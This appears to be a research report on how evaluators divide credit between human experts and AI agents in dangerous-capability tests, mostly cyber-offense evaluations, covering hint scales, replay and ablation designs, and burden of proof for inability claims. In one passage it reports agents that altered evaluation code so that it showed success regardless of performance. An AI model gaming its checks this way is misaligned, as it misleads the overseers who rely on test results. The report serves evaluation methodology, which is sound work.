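Classifying interventions by category shows what kind of help the expert gave, but not how much. Graded hints rank the amount of help without measuring it in bits. Evaluators write a series of hints before the test, from vague to explicit, and find the least explicit one with which the agent succeeds.

*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) describes a detailed scale of this kind for programming students. It has eight levels:

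| Level | Help given |
|---|---|
| H0 | Encouragement, with no new content |
| H1 | The problem restated or clarified |
| H2 | A pointer to the relevant concept |
| H3 | A leading question about the next step |
| H4 | The approach described in words |
| H5 | A worked example of a different problem |
| H6 | An outline of the program with key lines missing |
| H7 | The full solution |

On this scale, I4 would be H0 and I2 roughly H2. I3 has no obvious place, because none of the levels covers telling someone they have made a mistake. The levels are in order but not equally spaced, so an agent that needs H4 has not necessarily received twice as much help as one that needs H2, and averaging the levels across tasks would be misleading.

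Graded hints can show where an agent gets stuck. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested agents on simulated networks at three hint levels. In attacks on websites, giving agents the vulnerable addresses raised their average best-of-three success rate by 12.12 percentage points, and more specific hints added only another 3.33. Once inside a network, agents gained nothing from a map of it, but hints about particular weaknesses added 13.42 points. The main difficulty seems to have been finding the target on websites and knowing how to attack it inside a network. A single total in bits would not show this difference.

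Writing good hints takes expert time. *Graders should cheat* (2025) has a language model extract them from a reference solution and makes a problem easier by adding more of them. This needs little expert time, but the hints may be useless to an agent that takes a different route.

Evaluators can also withhold hints until the agent stalls. *FlashAdventure* (2025) did this with agents playing computer adventure games. In one detective game, an agent without hints reached only one milestone in 1,000 turns. When it received a hint after every 100 steps without progress, it reached every milestone within 758 turns. In another case, the model did not reach even the first milestone despite guidance. Hints triggered by a fixed rule are easier to reproduce than an expert's reactions, but an agent that stalls more often receives more of them. Evaluators therefore need to report how many hints the agent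 used as well as whether it finished.

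## Combining the evidence into a statement of credit

Each of these designs can support only a particular kind of claim about credit, so evaluators should write down the claim before choosing a design.

| Claim | Design that can support it | Main cost | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The agent could have done this alone" | Agent-only arm, with crashes repaired | Computing time | A small budget makes the agent look weak, and repairs that contain hints make it look strong |
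| "The expert could have done this alone" | Human-only arm | Expert hours | Experts who know the exercise look too strong, and a short time limit makes them look too weak |
| "This hint was decisive" | Replay with a placebo for one run, ablation for runs in general | Dozens of runs per hint | Two hints that could replace each other both look worthless |
| "The help was trivial" | Coding by people who don't know the outcome, then ablation or replay | Coders' time and the extra runs | Evaluators mistake a small test that finds no effect for proof that there is none |
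| "The pair can do what neither can" | All three arms | The highest of the five | The arms get different repairs or too few attempts |

"Trivial" can mean that the help contained little information or that it had little effect, so the claim should state which. "Decisive" also needs a qualifier, because a hint can make one run succeed but rarely matter in others.

### A statement for the invented run

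The invented results fit into one short statement:

> The agent broke into the network in 5 of 20 attempts (25%, 95% interval 11–47%) when the only help it received was having its tools restarted after each crash. Experts without the agent also succeeded in 5 of 20. Experts working with the agent succeeded in 14 of 20 (70%, interval 48–85%). The advice to examine the backup service raised the success rate by about 40 percentage points (interval 12–68). The tests were too small to show whether correcting the agent's misreading helped, or whether the success rate of expert and agent together exceeds the sum of their separate rates.

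A real statement would also give the model version, the time limit, the agent's computing budget and the number of interventions. This one leaves out the Shapley shares because they depend on a convention, and the bits because they don't predict success.

The agent gets in without advice about one time in four, and nobody can say whether the recorded run would have been one of those times. The statement of credit therefore can't support a claim that the agent did it alone or that it needed the expert.

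### How one label changes the split

The 25% for the agent depends on treating the restart as part of the infrastructure. If it counts as the expert's help, the agent's rate is 10%, and the shares change too:

| | Restart counts as expert's help | Restart counts as infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 10% | 25% |
| Expert alone | 25% | 25% |
| Expert and agent together | 70% | 70% |
| Joint effect | 35 points | 20 points |
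| Expert's Shapley share | 42.5 points | 35 points |
| Agent's Shapley share | 27.5 points | 35 points |

Both parties now receive 35 points, so the expert's lead disappears even though neither party's skill has changed. Because the Shapley value splits the joint effect equally, the gap between the two shares equals the gap between the solo rates. The original 15-point gap had a 95% interval from −8 to 38, so the tests could not have ranked the two parties even before the change.

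Treating the restart as infrastructure is the better choice. Experts working alone can restart their own tools, so their 25% already includes restarts. METR's guidelines always class bugs, including crashed runs and broken tools, as spurious failures. Evaluators may count such a run as a success under the guidelines, but that is risky here because an agent whose tools crash early might have failed later anyway.

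The same guidelines list waiting for confirmation or approval among the spurious failures, so I4 ("keep going") is a permitted repair. I3 isn't, because it corrected a mistake about a technical message, which is closer to METR's real failures.

I2 spans two of METR's categories. METR classes an agent's habit of pursuing unpromising strategies for too long as a tradeoff, and lets evaluators decide whether to correct it during the test. It classes a lack of task-specific hints as a real failure. In I2, "leave the web server" addresses the habit and "examine the backup service" supplies the missing hint. In the replay, general advice to change course accounted for 25 of I2's 40 points, so an evaluator who permits that correction would credit the expert's hint with only the other 15.

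METR suggests testing whether a failure comes from an agent's habits by asking whether an attentive person with no expertise in the field and no special knowledge of the task could notice and correct it. Such a person might notice six failed attacks in a row, but would probably not know that the backup service was a promising target. Evaluators should settle these labels before they see the results, and report both versions if the conclusion depends on them.

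### When two designs disagree

Withholding I1 lowered performance by 55 points, more than withholding any of the expert's messages, yet I1 carried 0 bits of information. These results are compatible because an intervention's effect and its information content are separate measures. If the question is what the model can do, an intervention that has a large effect but carries no information is a repair, and every arm should include it. I2 had a large effect and also carried information, so it is good evidence that the expert supplied part of the solution.

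When designs give different estimates, evaluators should check whether they cover the same situations and give the agent the same help afterwards before treating the difference as an error. I3 was worth 5 points in the ablation and 25 in the replay because the misreading occurred in only some runs. If both the situations and the later help match, a technical fault is more likely, such as a restored state that differs from the original or a script that sends its messages at the wrong moments.

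When an expert's reading of the transcript conflicts with a replay, the replay should usually take precedence. Shah cites a benchmark on which the best automated judges correctly named the step that caused a failure only about 14% of the time. Canale and Soulis cite a finding that always blaming the last step matched the labels in existing test sets 67% to 96% of the time, but did little better than chance on failures where replay could confirm the decisive step. These results concern failures, but naming the turning point of a successful run is much the same problem.

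### An order of work for a small budget

The following order is a recommendation reasoned from the evidence, and no published study appears to have tested it.

1. Log every intervention and save the state before it.
2. Run the agent alone, with repairs.
3. Replay the two or three most substantive interventions.
4. Add a human-only arm if the claim needs one.

Logging comes first because evaluators can't recover a state they didn't save. The logs may also show that there is no success to attribute. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives examples of agents that changed the evaluation code to report success regardless of how they performed. It also warns that an agent can show a dangerous ability in a run that fails, which an outcome score would miss.

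The agent-only arm needs almost no expert time and can make the later steps unnecessary. In the invented run, the agent broke in without advice in 5 of 20 attempts, so an evaluator who only wants to know whether it can do so needs no further steps.

A small computing budget can make this arm's results misleading. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared seven models on simulated attacks and found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no technical skill from the operator. An evaluator who gives the agent too few tokens might therefore credit the expert with a gain that more tokens could have produced. In its example protocol, METR (2024) recommends a budget of at least twice what it would cost to pay a person to do the task.

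Replaying I2 and I3 with 20 continuations in each arm takes 80 continuations, whereas testing every combination of the four interventions takes 320 full runs. People who don't know the outcome should choose which messages to replay. If the run contains dozens of small corrections, evaluators can instead withhold help at random during live runs. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) randomises interventions in this way at intermediate decision points and uses the estimated effects to attribute success or risk to specific decisions. It finds that reviewing the agent's tool calls helped with several groups of orders in a set of simulated retail tasks.

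The human-only arm comes last because it takes many hours of expert work and is unnecessary for a claim about what the agent can do alone. UK AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete its simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, so twenty attempts at a task of that length would take 400 hours.

### Who bears the burden of proof

Evaluators sometimes have to judge an inability claim before anyone has worked out how much of the success to credit to the model and how much to the expert. For example, a developer may say that the model could not have succeeded without the expert's help, when the log is too poor to replay the run.

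One side would count this success against the claim, because missing a dangerous capability is usually a worse error than a false alarm. METR's example protocol treats statistical uncertainty similarly. If a safety argument requires 95% confidence that a model is below a threshold, and the 95% interval includes the threshold, evaluators must either keep running the tasks until it no longer does, correcting for stopping early, or treat the model as above the threshold. Suppose the threshold in the invented exercise is a 20% success rate without advice. Even if the restart counts as the expert's help, the agent's 2 successes in 20 have a 95% interval from 3% to 30%, so the developer could not claim that the agent is below the threshold.

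METR also expects the first response to a worrying result to be modest, often a pause to develop better tests, which makes false alarms easier to accept. METR is wary of evaluators lowering a score by labeling successes "spurious", since they could do this to get the result they want. Dismissing a success because an expert helped creates the same temptation.

OpenAI followed the cautious approach with GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, while testing continued, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level of cyber capability, the highest in its framework. It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level. One case can't show how often such caution will be justified, but in this one OpenAI did not have to reverse its decision.

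The other side replies that a good enough expert can help any agent succeed. If the expert dictates every command, the agent only has to enter them. If every assisted success counted against a claim that a model can't do a task, a determined expert could refute any such claim. Developers would then have a reason to keep experts out of tests, and evaluators would lose a good way to find out how close a model is to succeeding.

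A middle rule would use the human-only result. Unresolved credit would count against the claim unless experts working alone did about as well as expert and agent together, in which case evaluators would ignore the assisted success. Three invented cases test the rule:

| Case | Agent alone | Expert alone | Pair | What the rule says about the pair's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong expert, weak agent | 0% | 75% | 80% | Ignore it |
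| Strong expert, strong agent | 70% | 75% | 80% | Ignore it |
| Each needs the other | 0% | 0% | 70% | Count it against the claim |

The rule works in the first case, where the agent succeeded because of the expert. In the second, following it means dismissing the success of an agent that can do the task alone. In the third, whether the rule works depends on the claim being assessed, because the success is evidence against a claim that the agent doesn't help skilled attackers, but not against a claim that it can't act alone.

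The middle rule therefore suits claims about what an agent adds to an expert, although those claims don't require dividing the credit. They depend on the gap in success rate between the pair and the expert working alone, and a small gap is hard to establish. With 20 attempts per arm, rates of 80% and 75% give an interval for the gap of −21 to 31 points. Keeping the upper end below 20 points would take about 60 attempts per arm.

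Whoever claims that the agent can't do the task alone should probably keep the burden of proof and meet it with an agent-only arm. This answers most of the objection about a determined expert, since an agent that depends entirely on the expert will fail without one. If even rare successes matter, the test has to be large, because ruling out a success rate above 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. But these runs need no experts, so they mainly take computing time.

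Failed attempts by people using AI can't replace this test. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which people almost never solved the harder hacking challenges, even with AI tools. When the researchers later gave the same challenges to Claude Code with newer models, it solved each one in under an hour with little guidance. This shows how quickly a claim that AI can't do a task can become outdated when it is based on the failures of people using AI. It doesn't show that the people had held the AI back, because the newer models may account for much of the difference.

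### What published protocols say about human help

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the clearest recent rule on human help. Internal experts supervised long attacks on real software, including a browser and the core of an operating system. They could step in only for safety and validation, and could not give the model knowledge or ideas or influence the direction of its research. OpenAI contrasts this with ordinary security work, in which a person points the agent at a familiar target and steers it away from dead ends. This rule would have forbidden I2.

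The browser test still included a human request that is hard to classify. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack, but the experts then found that the browser version they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. The request can reasonably be treated as a repair because it mostly corrected an error in the test, but Astra also learned from it that the job was unfinished and that its existing attack was worth adapting. Astra completed the operating-system test within 12 hours with no reported redirection, so that test is clearer evidence of what it can do without human intervention.

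Some outside evaluators also withhold directions from the start. The security company Irregular says in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that it doesn't tell the model where to look or how to attack when testing it on real software and hardware.

METR allows more help but asks evaluators to read every run that fell short of the best possible score and explain the failure. Under its guidelines, a third party can check these explanations against the transcripts. METR doesn't ask there for a similar account of runs that succeeded after a repair. Those runs need one even more, because if evaluators mislabelled a hint as a repair, the expert's work would look like evidence of the model's ability.

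Some inability claims rest on much less formal evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because the model had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests. Employees can judge real work that no benchmark covers, but they mostly see what the model does with their help. If they overlook the model's contributions, as many analysts seem to have done in Herdağdelen and colleagues' experiment, the survey would make the inability claim look stronger than it is.

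### Questions to ask of a published summary

A reader who sees only a summary can still check a few things:

1. Is the claim about the agent alone, the expert's gain from the agent, or the pair?
2. What could people do during the run, and what help did they give before it?
3. How many interventions were there, and how many contained part of the solution?
4. Did the agent also run without the expert, with crashes repaired and enough computing time?
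5. If the claim is about what the agent adds, did experts attempt the task without it?
6. How many attempts were there, and which ones do the figures leave out?
7. Who classified the help, and did they already know the outcome?

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) shows why the exact wording matters. It describes the Critical level as the ability to find and exploit flaws "without a person guiding each step", but one of the two formal conditions for that level says "without human intervention". A model that received one good hint halfway through could fit the description but fail the condition. The summary also calls the tests "expert-led", which could suggest that experts steered the model. The system card sets out the limits on the experts' role, which answers the second question. The sixth question remains partly open because OpenAI reports a success on each target but no success rate.

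OpenAI's claim to have built an "automated research intern" is harder to assess. OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company also disclosed that more than half of the successful tasks in one group needed at least one human intervention. Fortune (2026) says the tasks in that group took agents four to eight hours, while eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* says they were estimated to take a human that long. An agent might finish a six-hour human task in minutes, so the two accounts imply very different amounts of independent work.

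The Rundown AI adds that OpenAI's charts of success exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. If people intervened more often in those tasks, the published share would understate how much they helped. A task also counts the same toward the share whether a person restarted a program or supplied a complete research plan. The share shows that people often stepped in, but not how often the agent would have failed if they hadn't.
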